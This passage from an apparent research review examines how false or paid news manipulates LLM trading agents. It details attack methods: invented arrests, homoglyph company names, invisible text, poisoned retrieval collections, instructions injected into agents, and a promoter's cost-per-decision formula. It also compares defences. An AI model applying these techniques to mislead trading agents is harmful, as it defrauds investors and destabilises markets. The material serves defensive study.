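The agent did take into account which company a story was about. Stories that named a company other than the one being traded changed only 7% of its decisions, so a promoter could not spread the cost of one false story over many stocks.

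### Named sources and urgent wording

Wang and Saxena also reworded five of their successful items. The false report of an arrest had changed every decision, but it changed none once they removed either its named source or its urgent wording, even though the claim stayed the same. Describing claims as unconfirmed cut the success rate by 60% to 80%, while text length made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility and does not verify the claim. Real breaking news has the same signs, so an agent that ignored every report containing them would miss real events.

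The fall from 100% to zero comes from one item about one stock, with five trials for each wording. The effect does not hold generally, even for this agent. The printed examples of invented indicators and of claims about market mood cite no source, yet items of those kinds changed 65% and 51% of decisions. Perhaps the model treats a missing source as a warning sign in a report of an arrest but not in a technical reading.

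Some newer models act on a report that cites no source. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models a position in a stock and a single unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about named sources. Lu and Zhang tested AI forecasters that search 17.4 million news articles and estimate the probability of an event, such as the cryptocurrency company Tether becoming insolvent. Five false articles moved the estimate by about 21 percentage points on average. The effect was almost identical whether the articles carried the name of a major news agency, an obscure website or a publisher that appeared often in the collection.

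But Wang and Saxena removed a source from inside the story, while Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher's name. Lu and Zhang had also asked for articles that quoted named officials and analysts, and their program reduced each article to bullet points before making a forecast, which may have removed the publisher's name. Both results are consistent with a model that gives weight to the people quoted in a story and ignores who published it. If so, a well-known website would help a promoter mainly by getting an article retrieved, and would do little to make it more persuasive. Lu and Zhang tested only small open models, however, and larger ones may give more weight to the publisher.

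### Differences between models

In most of Wang and Saxena's trials, a label marked the false item as adversarial. False stories outside an experiment have no such label, so the researchers also tested four models with and without it. For this they used three stocks (Apple, Tesla and Nvidia) and the 12 items about company and market events that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. In a separate test, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 five of the strongest items from the main experiment, with the label.

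| Model | Five strong items, labelled | Twelve strong items, labelled | Same twelve, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 45% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Not tested | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked immune in the labelled test but changed its decision almost half the time in the unlabelled one. The label may not be the only reason, because the labelled items came at the end of the news and the unlabelled ones at the beginning. The 62% in the main experiment could still be too low for this kind of agent, because those items had the label. But the unlabelled figures are higher than a typical false story would produce, because Wang and Saxena chose items that had already worked on another model.

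GPT-5 was no harder to mislead overall than GPT-4o, but the two models failed on different items. GPT-5 acted on invented technical indicators in 60% of trials. GPT-4o never did, probably because they contradicted the real ones it had been given. False facts changed 43% of GPT-5's decisions and 93% of GPT-4o's. The false arrest report never worked on the two stocks where GPT-5 had no position, but on the three it already favoured, the report reversed its decision in anywhere from a third to all of the trials. These comparisons use only five stocks and one or two items of each kind, which is too few to rank the models.

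The three newer models in Wang and Saxena's other study did no better. They also sold their whole position after reading real hoaxes, including the false Emulex press release. GPT-4o-mini had changed its decision only 29% of the time after a report of an SEC investigation, but it usually owned none of the stock. The newer models all started with shares to sell, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

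The owner's goals had a clearer effect. Wang and Saxena tried five descriptions of the investor, including a day trader, a retiree and a buy-and-hold investor. Across the five, the rate of selling after the false SEC headline fell from 77% to 53% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 100% to 67% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents for long-term savers and for investors seeking undervalued stocks kept their shares.

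None of these experiments included the strongest models available in December 2026, so their results are a better guide to agents that run on cheap models.

### Would it work for a promoted stock?

A promoter needs buyers, so the direction of a change matters. Wang and Saxena recorded the direction in a second experiment with 22 false reports of events such as takeovers, drug approvals and poor earnings. The reports changed 543 of 990 decisions, or 55%. In 474 of those, or 48% of all decisions, the agent did what the report was meant to make it do. Most of the other changes were purchases cancelled after bad news, which could still help someone betting that the price would fall.

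The nine events that were plainly good for the stock changed 64% of decisions on average, compared with 48% for the other thirteen. An agent that owns no shares can respond to good news by buying, but it may have no way to act on bad news.

These events were invented, though, and much paid promotion, like Galena's, consists of praise. The closest equivalent in this experiment, a vague report that investors were becoming keen on the stock, changed only 29% of decisions. False reports of a takeover approach and a drug approval changed 78% and 80%. A promoter could reach those higher rates by inventing an event, but a company or regulator can deny an event more easily than an opinion.

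Wang and Saxena also didn't test what happens before an agent makes a decision. They skipped retrieval and chose which stock the agent would consider. An agent that never considers a tiny company won't buy its shares, however persuasive the article is.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a trading agent that retrieves news from a collection. The paper's system rewrites real news, changing a figure, a cause or the overall tone but staying close to the original, and adds the result to that collection. The agent traded Bitcoin once a day on 60 days of data from March and April 2023. About 69% of the items it retrieved were false, but only 16 of its 60 decisions (27%) changed.

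That is less than half of Wang and Saxena's rate. Subtle edits may persuade less than a report of an arrest, and the agent also saw some real news about the same asset. However, AutoRedTrader's attacker has more power than someone who can only publish. The attacker learns from the agent's earlier decisions and adds text to the agent's instructions, for example to make the agent overconfident. Without that text, 14 decisions changed instead of 16, a difference too small to show that the text mattered.

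Lu and Zhang show that the effect of false articles can depend heavily on retrieval. When one of their five false articles was the top search result, the forecast moved by 26 percentage points on average. When the highest-ranked false article was between seventh and twentieth, the forecast moved by 8 points, and when the program retrieved none of them, it hardly moved. The program retrieved 84% of the false articles, but Lu and Zhang had put them directly into the collection, so this figure doesn't measure how likely a search engine is to find a new web page.

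They also measured the effect of more articles. One article pushed 56% of the targeted forecasts across the 50% line, three pushed 70%, five 74% and ten 89%. Each extra article therefore had less effect than the first, much as extra posts brought fewer and fewer citations from AI search tools.

Some of that movement had nothing to do with the articles being false. Five balanced articles on the same subjects pushed 30% of the forecasts above the line. Subtracting that share leaves 44 percentage points for the five false ones. Wang and Saxena made no such comparison, and they acknowledge that adding any text might have some effect. The false arrest report stopped working after a small change in wording, which suggests that this effect is minor, at least for that report.

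Another gap is that no real report contradicted the false one. In their crowded news feed, Wang and Saxena added only headlines about the wider market, and they leave a test with contradictory reports about the same company to future work. This is a serious omission for a large company, because a denial usually comes quickly and an agent that reads both may well ignore the false story. It matters less for a tiny company, because days may pass before anyone writes about the claim.

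The choice of companies is harder to correct for. Six of the 15 were worth more than $1 trillion each, and Wang and Saxena call a company small if it is worth less than $20 billion. The companies in the SEC's fake-article cases were worth $41.3 million on average. A model's training data includes a great deal about Apple and perhaps nothing about a company worth $41 million, so the model would have less basis for rejecting a false story about the smaller company. It might also have less basis for buying the stock. The three smallest companies in the experiment averaged 54% and the six largest 63%, but the agent had already planned to buy two of the three smallest. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size, and it can't be extended to companies hundreds of times smaller.

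### Orders worth $16,000

Wang and Saxena also had the agent trade day by day over two months of past prices, with $10,000 of its own and another $10,000 it could borrow. Each favourable false item led it to buy about $16,000 of stock, 80% of what it could spend. The amount depends on the size of the account, so an agent with $1,000 and no borrowing would buy $800 of stock if it spent the same share.

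A $16,000 order is large for the smallest stocks. The promoted stocks that Frieder and Zittrain studied traded about $3,400 on the days with the heaviest spam, so the order would be nearly five times that total. The agent could not have bought that much without pushing the price up sharply. Wang and Saxena's simulation leaves out this price effect because it fills every order at the next opening price, regardless of size.

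The $16,000 goes to whoever sells the agent its shares. To profit, the person who posted the false story must already own some of the stock or trade ahead of the agents. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate that someone trading ahead of the agents in a thinly traded stock could make about $10 per agent, or $10,000 if a thousand agents reacted. That person would need money and fast trading as well as a social media account. A promoter who received shares for almost nothing is in a better position, because they could sell up to $16,000 of them to each agent.

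*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes a simulated trader that can also post to the social media feed of a second agent, which trades on the mood of what it reads. The researchers told the trader only to maximise its rewards. They say their results support the idea that the trader could learn to profit by influencing the feed, but they trained and tested it on just five days of past orders.

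### What the victims lost

The agents' owners did not always lose money either, because their results depended on how prices moved after the false news changed the agents' trades. When Wang and Saxena fed the agent favourable false news throughout the two months, its accounts ended $1,309 higher on average than without it. Most of the gain came from one stock, Micron, which was rising. Repeated unfavourable false news cost the accounts $309 on average, mainly by keeping the agent out of stocks that went up. A single false item made hardly any difference to profits.

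Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same with Bitcoin. The agent made 23.5% without false news and 22.3% with false news from AutoRedTrader. When they tried three other ways of generating false news, the agent changed fewer decisions than it had with AutoRedTrader, and its returns rose to between 40% and 53%.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports larger losses. The researchers gave an agent $5,000 to invest in about 100 large Nasdaq companies for a month. It made 11.6% with real news added to its other information, 7.8% without the added news and 5.3% when false stories replaced the real ones. The false stories cost it about $317 compared with real news and about $128 compared with no added news. The agent put as much as 80% of its money into one stock, so one or two trades could account for most of the difference.

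A second agent, which followed fixed steps, made 5.8% with the false news. Yan and colleagues describe it as more stable. But their comparison doesn't include a run of that agent with real news, so it is unclear how much the false news cost it.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, report the largest loss. Their trading program combines a price forecast with a language model's judgement of whether headlines are good or bad for each of ten large companies. They altered the headlines about one company on one day, in ways a human reader would not notice. One method replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, so the program did not recognise the company. The other added invisible text that made the news sound worse.

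Starting with $1 million, the program made 19.2% over 14 months without interference. The replaced letters reduced this return by 3.7 percentage points on average, and the hidden text by 3.2. In the worst case, altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024 reduced the return by 17.7 points. Rizvani and colleagues call this a loss of annual return, although they measured it over the whole 14 months. Altering Nvidia's headlines on 29 February raised the return by 4.6 points.

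One day's headlines about one company could cost so much because the effects built up, as each changed trade also changed how much cash the program had for later ones. Both methods produced the same worst loss, on the same company and day. This suggests that the damage came from missing a particular Tesla trade, and that how the headline misled the program hardly mattered.

This attacker also needs more access than a stock promoter usually has, because they have to change the headline at the publisher or on its way to the program. The language model in this system only scores headlines, so the results do not directly show what an LLM agent would do with an ordinary false article.

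| Study | What the attacker can change | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena, main experiment | Text in the agent's news | 15 US stocks on one day | 62% of decisions changed |
| Wang and Saxena, newer models | One headline | An existing position in a stock | Sales in 77% to 100% of cases |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | The news collection and the agent's instructions | Bitcoin over 60 days | 27% of decisions changed |
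| Lu and Zhang | The news collection | 500 forecasting questions | One article moved 56% of targeted forecasts across the 50% line |
| Yan and colleagues | News inside the agent's own feeds | About 100 large stocks over a month | Return of 5.3% instead of 11.6% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Headlines at the publisher or in transit | Ten large stocks over 14 months | Return 3 to 4 points lower on average, 17.7 at worst |

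### Many agents selling at once

All these experiments used past prices, which don't react to the agent's trades. Wang and Saxena therefore built a simulated market in which agents' sales push the price down. Each agent started with 300 shares and followed the decisions that one of the three newer models had made in the earlier tests. After a single false headline, 400 agents sold within about four minutes. The price fell by almost 10% on average, and the market crashed in every run, meaning the price dropped at least 5% below the stock's underlying value.

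The agents did so much damage because they all sold everything at almost the same time. When each agent traded on its own schedule, at intervals between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, while 600 caused one in 97%. When the headline reached only half of the agents, 200 were too few to cause a crash, but 400 still caused one every time.

These numbers depend on how much buying Wang and Saxena assumed from other investors. In a simulated market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. They point out that this is only 1% of the accounts that Robinhood customers had opened for their own agents by September 2026. But those 1,500 agents would all have to own the same stock, read the same headline and react as if they ran on the same model. That seems more plausible for Nvidia than for a company worth $40 million, although far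 fewer agents could move the smaller company's price.

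## Agent designs and source checks that raise the cost

A manipulator may need only one post to fool a trading agent with a false report. Protections make manipulation harder if they force the manipulator to get a second source, break into an authenticated channel, publish more, or mislead more agents because each one trades less. Most of these protections also have drawbacks for the agent's owner, since they delay trades or lead the agent to ignore real news.

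Few published designs include such protections. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 designs and found none that both checked where a story came from and looked for a second source. Seven of the 15 had released code, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model.

### Teams of agents

Many developers split the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three such designs on eight stocks, using one item from each of their five kinds of false or slanted news. The first is a chain in which a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to a trader. In the second, three analysts cover the company's finances, its price chart and the market's mood, and an aggregator combines their views for the trader. The third is a debate in which three analysts exchange views over two rounds and the trader reads the whole record.

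| Share of decisions changed | Single agent | Chain | Analysts and aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| A vague claim about mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

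These figures compare each team with what the single agent would have done without the false item, so a team could have looked resistant just because it rarely traded. When Wang and Saxena instead compared each team with its own normal decisions, the averages were 31% for the chain, 10% for the aggregator and 84% for the debate.

Debate fails because the analysts are not independent. They all read the same feed, repeat its false story to one another, and leave the trader with a record in which three analysts seem to agree. The manipulator doesn't need to know that the agents debate. The original story already succeeded 97% of the time against a debate, and adding a false claim that analysts unanimously wanted to sell raised that only to 100%.

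The aggregator compares the story with the other analysts' views and the real price indicators, then gives the trader a hedged summary, but it does not remove the story. In every run of all three team designs, the false claim reappeared in the output of at least one agent before the trader. An owner who read the analysts' notes, or another program that traded on them, would still be exposed to the claim.

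The aggregator's protection may also have greater drawbacks than Wang and Saxena's figures suggest. They report almost no false alarms, but they measured these on ordinary feeds and never gave the team a true report of an arrest. The team can check invented indicators against real ones, but nothing in the feed shows whether an arrest took place, so it probably ignores most true reports of arrests as well. The team also takes longer to decide; one published team design, TradingAgents, needed over four minutes per decision.

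### Votes, and the difference between buying and selling

A promoter with shares to sell needs agents to buy, and some agent designs resist false news much better in one direction, buying or selling, than in the other. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, using Bitcoin and four large technology-related stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. Three analysts covered prices, news and social media. The researchers replaced a tenth of the news articles with false ones and counted an attack as successful only when the decision changed to the one they wanted. The results below are for GPT-4.1.

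| How the team decides | Changed to sell | Changed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's, then an agent combines them | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Each analyst passes its report to the next | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One agent combines all the reports | 5.6% | 23.6% |

The vote almost always blocked false reasons to sell but let through many false reasons to buy. On 44.6% of the days when the attack could have caused a purchase, at least one unaffected analyst was already voting to buy, so misleading one more was enough for a majority. When the researchers corrupted two of the three analysts, the success rate for purchases rose to 68.7%. A vote therefore forces the manipulator to corrupt a second channel only when the other analysts disagree with the false story.

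Na and colleagues also tested two attacks that did not rely on false articles. One used hidden instructions, and the other altered an analyst's instructions. Across all three attacks, a single GPT-4.1 agent switched to buying 70.2% of the time, while the four team designs averaged between 29.1% and 48.1%. The same designs gave much less protection with Qwen3-235B, where the single agent's rate was 87.9% and the teams' rates were 60.1% to 82.2%.

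*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured lost returns instead. Its agents traded Apple for one month in 2021 while an attacker filled part of the social media feed with negative posts. A single agent's return fell by 5.2 percentage points when 15% of the posts it read were false. A team with separate analysts for social media, news and company finances lost only 0.6 points at 15%, but 3.2 points at 30%. The attacker had to supply a larger share of the posts to do serious damage to the team.

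Two other designs lost at most 1.3 points even when 75% of the posts were false. In one of them, one coordinator looked only for good signs, a second looked only for bad ones, and a third weighed their reports. This design resembles the debate that failed in Wang and Saxena's test, but Sua and colleagues left the news and company data untouched, so two of the three analysts had genuine evidence. Independent evidence may matter more than how the agents talk to each other, though one stock in one month is a weak basis for that conclusion.

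Attacks with a low success rate can still cause large losses. In Na and colleagues' test, false articles caused purchases about equally often in the team that voted and the team in which each analyst passed its report on. But they reduced the voting team's return by 12.0 points and the other team's by 5.0.

### Cautious settings and crowded feeds

An owner can get some protection by changing one instruction so that the agent trades conservatively. In Wang and Saxena's test of trading settings, false news changed 70% of an aggressive agent's decisions, 55% of a medium one's and 28% of a conservative one's. Against a promoter who needs new buyers, the protection is stronger than the 28% suggests, because false news never changed the conservative agent's decision to leave a stock alone. The drawback is that a conservative agent will also pass up genuine opportunities unless it is highly confident.

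The agent's tendency to ignore stories about the wrong company is a weaker protection. Such stories changed only 7% of its decisions, but the protection failed most often between related companies. Stories about Apple, Tesla or Amazon changed about a third of decisions about Nvidia. A manipulator can also have a language model write a separate story for each target at little cost.

Adding more headlines did not help. False news still succeeded every time among 240 headlines, although the added ones only repeated a dozen items about the wider market. A crowded feed makes the manipulator publish more only if it pushes the false item out of the text the agent reads.

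Reading fewer articles can make an agent easier to manipulate. Lu and Zhang compared a forecaster that kept up to ten relevant articles with one that kept up to five and had stricter standards. The false articles were written to be relevant, so they took up a larger share of the shorter list and moved the stricter forecaster's predictions slightly more.

### Why a filter that reads only the text fails

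Suppose a post says that federal investigators arrested a chief executive this morning. The words are the same whether or not the arrest happened, so a filter that checks only the words must either block both the true and false versions or let both through.

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spot altered financial news. GPT-4.1 changed a number, direction, tone or cause in each of 1,826 news paragraphs. Fourteen models then saw one paragraph at a time and judged whether it was true. The best was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, and examples raised the best score only to 56.7%. When given both versions of a paragraph, the models could identify the kind of change 85% to 97% of the time.

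Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, seem to contradict this. After training on such paragraphs, their models classified single ones with up to 96.3% accuracy. But that result may not carry over to new stories. In one of their examples, the true version says that Hilton's shares had risen 11.2% since its last earnings report and the false one says 0.6%, and nothing in the wording shows which is right. Most of the false paragraphs that the models missed came from stories for which neither version was in the training data. The models may have partly memorized the stories, or learned GPT-4.1's writing habits, much as classifiers for fake articles may have learned the habits of a few writers.

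An attacker can easily change the writing habits that a filter looks for. Lu and Zhang tried a filter that rejected text a language model found too predictable. It removed every false article at a setting that also rejected 5% of genuine news. When they turned up the randomness in the model that wrote the false articles, the filter caught only 31% of them. The change cost nothing, and the articles were about as persuasive as before.

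### Waiting for a second source

An agent can refuse to act until another source confirms a claim. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, this rule prevented the crash caused by a false headline, because they assumed no second source would carry the headline. When they assumed that a copy in another outlet would fool a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

Such copies may be cheap. Liu, Hong and colleagues got 13 posts on five websites for $14, so requiring a claim to appear on any two websites adds almost nothing to the cost of manipulation. Even well-known sources may not be independent. When a false tariff report spread in 2025, Reuters cited CNBC, which had picked up the claim from social media.

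A stronger version limits how much each article can count. Lu and Zhang made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. One false article moved the estimate by only 3 percentage points, but five moved it by 13 because they outnumbered the honest ones. The manipulator therefore has to supply most of the articles the agent retrieves. That could take many articles for Apple but perhaps only two or three for a tiny company. This method also made forecasts more accurate when there were no false articles, although it needs an extra model call for each article.

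Some models already ask for confirmation. Wang and Saxena showed GPT-5.6 Luna the false AP tweet and a 2023 hoax about an explosion at the Pentagon. The model held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, nearly always saying that the report needed confirmation. But it sold every time it read the Emulex press release. Gemini 3.5 Flash often recognised the AP tweet as a famous hoax when the tweet named Barack Obama, which it could not do with a new hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, the model sold in 96% of cases.

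A day trader loses much more by waiting than a long-term saver does, because the first report of a real event often has only one source and the price may move within minutes. For a tiny company, a second independent report may never come. An agent that required a second report would avoid many promotions but also miss true news about such companies, and nobody has measured how much.

### Signed announcements

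A list of approved publishers is a simpler check. When Lu and Zhang accepted only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their collection, false articles from obscure websites had no effect, and the restriction did not make forecasts less accurate when there were no false articles. But the publisher's name was only a label in the database. When they put an approved name on the same false articles, they again pushed 77% of the targeted forecasts across the 50% line.

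A digital signature is harder to fake. The company signs its announcement with a secret key, and software uses a matching public key to check who signed it and whether anyone has changed the text. A forger would have to steal the secret key or trick someone into signing. XBRL International, the body behind a widely used format for digital company reports, argues for a global authentication standard. Among commercial services, Wiztrust says that leading companies in France's CAC 40 stock index use its system to certify announcements, and FinanceWire has introduced press releases that readers can verify. But trading agents cannot rely on signatures yet because no common system covers most companies.

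Signed releases might have stopped the Emulex hoax if traders had insisted on them, but a signature shows only who sent the text. Robert Murray filed his false offer for Fitbit in the SEC's database under a stolen name, so checking that it came from there would not have exposed it.

An agent that acted only on signed company announcements would ignore true reports of arrests, investigations and accounting fraud until the company confirmed them. Because companies have more reason to publish good news quickly than bad news, this rule could give the agent a more favourable picture of a company than an ordinary news feed would.

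### Limits on orders

A position limit forces a manipulator to mislead more agents to generate the same amount of buying, though each agent is still as easy to mislead. Wang and Saxena's agent spent about $16,000 of its $20,000 after one favourable item. If a rule outside the model capped any purchase based on an unverified claim at 2% of the $20,000, the agent could spend only $400, and it would take 40 agents to buy as much. The agent could still buy immediately, but its owner would earn only a fortieth as much when the news was true.

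An agent's design can have a similar effect by accident. When Yan and colleagues fed false news to their two agents, the one that followed fixed steps never put more than 19% of its money into one stock, while the freer one put in as much as 77%. The largest loss from a peak was 1.0% for the fixed-step agent and 4.9% for the freer one.

Limits can also reduce the damage when many agents sell at once. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a false headline lowered the price by almost 10%. Capping positions and stopping any agent that had lost 3% reduced the fall to 3.6%, while freezing new orders for ten minutes after a sudden drop reduced it to 1.1%. But when agents automatically sold after a 3% loss, each sale triggered others, and the price more than halved in 400 of 450 runs.

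The freeze sometimes started without any bad news, up to 2.4 times an hour on average for agents based on Gemini. But it did not hurt owners when the news was true. After real news that cut the stock's value by 8%, agents without controls sold too much and ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who held the stock. With the freeze and the limits, the price settled close to its new value. These tests covered only selling, and a freeze triggered by falling prices would not stop agents from buying a promoted stock.

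Existing rules provide some of this protection. The SEC requires brokers with direct market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and the EU requires algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders. But a credit limit applies regardless of the evidence for a trade, so an order based on a false post passes as easily as one based on a company filing.

### Paid but accurate praise

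Galena's paid articles would probably pass most of these checks. The SEC did not allege that the information in them was false. An agent looking for a second source could have found dozens of articles, some under invented names, without knowing that the company had paid for them all. Galena could also have signed the press releases that the writers drew on.

The aggregator might have helped, since it was cautious about vague enthusiasm. But one-sided evidence, the closest to paid praise of the five kinds of content Wang and Saxena tested, still changed 20% of the aggregator's decisions, more than any other kind. A position limit would work only if it applied to the agent's total holding in the company. If it applied to each article separately, the agent could buy a little more every time a new one appeared.

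These checks don't reveal who paid for an article. Telling the agent to look for disclosures would not have been enough, because many of Galena's writers denied being paid. An owner could forbid the agent to buy stock based on opinion articles. That would block this kind of promotion, but it would also keep the agent from using the honest analysis published on the same websites.

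## Estimating the cost of changing an agent's decision

Most source checks would let accurate paid praise through. What a promoter gets for the money then depends on how many agents read the article and how many act on it. Dividing the price of the article by the expected number of changed decisions gives the cost of each one:

C = P ÷ (r × s × N)

P is the placement cost, N is the number of agents that consider the stock while the article is online, r is the chance that one of them reads the article, and s is the chance that reading it changes the agent's decision. With N = 1,000, r = 0.1 and s = 0.46, the expected number of changed decisions is 46.

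The formula includes only the cost of the content. The costs of holding shares, selling them and risking a penalty belong in the promoter's profit equation, and they are about the same whether the buyers are people or agents.

### Measured and assumed inputs

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P, placement cost | $300 | Measured, from two payments in 2013 |
| r, chance of reading | 0.1 | Assumed |
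| s, success rate once read | 0.46 or 0.09 | Measured, mostly on large companies |
| N, agents considering the stock | 1 or 1,000 | Assumed |

DreamTeam paid a writer $300 for each of two articles, according to the SEC. That figure excludes DreamTeam's own fee, so it applies to a promoter who deals with writers directly.

The two values of s come from Wang and Saxena. False items that looked like ordinary headlines changed 46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions, the lowest rate among four models. The other value, 9%, is for a team of analysts whose reports pass through an aggregator. Neither test used a paid article about a tiny company.

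Nobody has measured r for trading agents. The nearest evidence is from Liu, Hong and colleagues. Their planted articles appeared in 17.5% of AI search answers, and 7.5% of answers repeated a distinctive claim from them. A value of 0.1 lies between those figures, but it may be too high for a single article, because they published nine on each topic, and none of the topics was a stock.

### One agent and a thousand agents

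| Content | Placement cost | One agent, s = 0.46 | 1,000 agents, s = 0.46 | One agent, s = 0.09 | 1,000 agents, s = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article at Galena's average price | $5,300 | $115,000 | $115 | $589,000 | $589 |
| DreamTeam article | $300 | $6,500 | $6.50 | $33,000 | $33 |
| Post from the Chinese seller | $1.08 | $23 | 2 cents | $120 | 12 cents |
| Post the promoter writes with AI | 1 cent | 22 cents | 0.02 cents | $1.11 | 0.1 cents |

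Buying $300 articles is an inefficient way for a promoter to influence one particular agent. At $6,500 per changed decision, it would take about 22 articles on average to change one. If each article is an independent attempt, 22 articles have about a 65% chance of working at least once. If the agent never searches the website that carries them, all 22 will fail.

With 1,000 agents, the same article costs $6.50 per changed decision because the promoter pays for it only once. If reaching Liu, Hong and colleagues' 17.5% takes nine articles, the placement cost rises to $2,700 and the cost per changed decision to about $34.

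### Which input matters most

Doubling r, s or N halves the cost, and doubling P doubles it. Some of these inputs could plausibly vary far more than others. In Wang and Saxena's results, s ranges from 9% for the aggregator to 72% for the most easily misled model in the unlabelled test, a factor of eight. Prices range from a cent to $5,300, a factor of 530,000. N could range from one to 150,000, the number of accounts that Robinhood customers had opened for their agents by late September. The number of agents and the price of the content therefore affect the cost far more than the choice of model does.

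But a cheap post is less likely to reach agents. The $1.08 post would be as cost-effective as the $300 article even if an agent had only a 1 in 2,800 chance of reading it. However, even a free post achieves nothing if agents never retrieve the site, and no AI search tool cited any of the 40 posts that Liu, Hong and colleagues put on their own blog.

A $5,300 article would cost $11,500 per changed decision for one agent, even if every agent were certain to read it, compared with $6,500 for the $300 article that only a tenth of agents read. To be worth the extra money, the more expensive article would have to reach more agents or persuade more of them. The comparison is a little unfair to Lidingo, because its fee also covered message-board posts.

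The values of s are probably too high for the kind of article that $300 bought. DreamTeam's writer praised Galena, whereas the 46% comes from invented events such as takeovers. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, vague claims about investors' enthusiasm or gloom changed about 26% of decisions. Only 52% of those changes went in the intended direction, so about 13% of decisions changed as intended, which raises the cost to around $23 per decision with 1,000 agents. Invented events give much better control over the direction, and 97% of the changes caused by false reports about insiders and executives went the intended way.

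### How much the agents would buy

Wang and Saxena's agent spent about $16,000 each time it acted on favourable false news. At that rate, a $300 article that changed 46 decisions would bring $736,000 of orders. With the aggregator, it would change nine decisions and bring $144,000 of orders. For a single agent, the expected orders would be $736 without the aggregator. With it, they would be $144, which is less than the price of the article.

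Real accounts seem to be much smaller. Customers held more than $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts by late October, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. Dividing that by 150,000 accounts gives an average of about $1,700. The true average may be lower, since customers had probably opened more accounts by October. Some of the money was also presumably already in shares. An agent that spent 80% of the estimated average would place an order of about $1,330, a twelfth of the size in the experiment.

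| 1,000 agents, r = 0.1 | s = 0.46 | s = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed decisions | 46 | 9 |
| Orders at $16,000 each | $736,000 | $144,000 |
| Orders at $1,330 each | $61,000 | $12,000 |

These totals are overstated because they count every changed decision as a purchase. Even so, $12,000 is more than three times the $3,400 traded in an average spam-promoted stock on the heaviest days in Frieder and Zittrain's sample, so nine agents could matter for a stock that small.

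The accounts may also grow. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on the call that the accounts had started from zero and that their use was accelerating. No comparable figures are available for the other brokers that let customers connect agents.

### Galena's budget

Galena paid its two promotion firms $530,000 in cash over about two years. The fairest comparison is with the change in the company's total market value, which can be given a minimum. Galena sold 17.5 million units of stock in September 2013. Counting each unit as one share, the rise in share price from about $2 to $7 added $87.5 million to the value of those shares alone. The promotion cost 0.6% of that, and an even smaller percentage of the gain on all the company's shares.

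The two campaigns had very different results. The SEC's figures imply that the first, which ran until April 2013, cost about $340,000, and it brought no lasting rise in the share price. The later one cost about $190,000, and the price more than tripled. Lidingo sold much the same service both times, so company news probably explains much of the difference, and the articles were probably less of a bargain than the later rise suggests.

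Mark Ahn's settlement implies 85 cents a share, which gives a more cautious estimate of $14.9 million on 17.5 million shares. The cash spent on promotion was 3.6% of that, though the estimate is still far from a measured effect.

Neither percentage can be compared with the cost of agents' orders. A $1,000 order for a thinly traded stock can raise the company's market value by much more than $1,000, because the new price applies to every share. The order may not raise the market value at all if the stock is heavily traded.

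### What the court cases leave out

The SEC is more likely to notice a promotion that moved a price or went on for years. Suppose 100 promoters run campaigns and only ten raise the share price. If the SEC catches half of those ten and 2% of the rest, it will bring about seven cases, and in five of them the promotion will have raised the price. Someone who read only the court files would estimate the success rate at about three-quarters, when it was a tenth.

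This bias has a limited effect on the formula because only P comes from court cases, and a writer's fee is the same whether or not the article succeeds. The usual price could still differ from the price in the SEC's sample. A promoter who hires one writer for one article leaves fewer emails and invoices than a firm with 13 clients. That promoter may pay less because no one has to manage the writer, or more because there is no promise of further work. If the usual price were twice or half the $300 estimate, the cost per changed decision would also double or halve, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty about N.

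The experimental results are also selected, since the 46% comes from items that had already worked on another model. But a promoter can also test stories and publish only the best, so this figure may be more realistic than one from unselected items.

### From one decision to a price

A share price combines the decisions of everyone who trades the stock. When promotion pushes the price too high, people who know better can sell, and the more it rises, the more they stand to gain. But nobody profits from correcting an agent that makes a bad purchase, and its owner may not notice the mistake for days.

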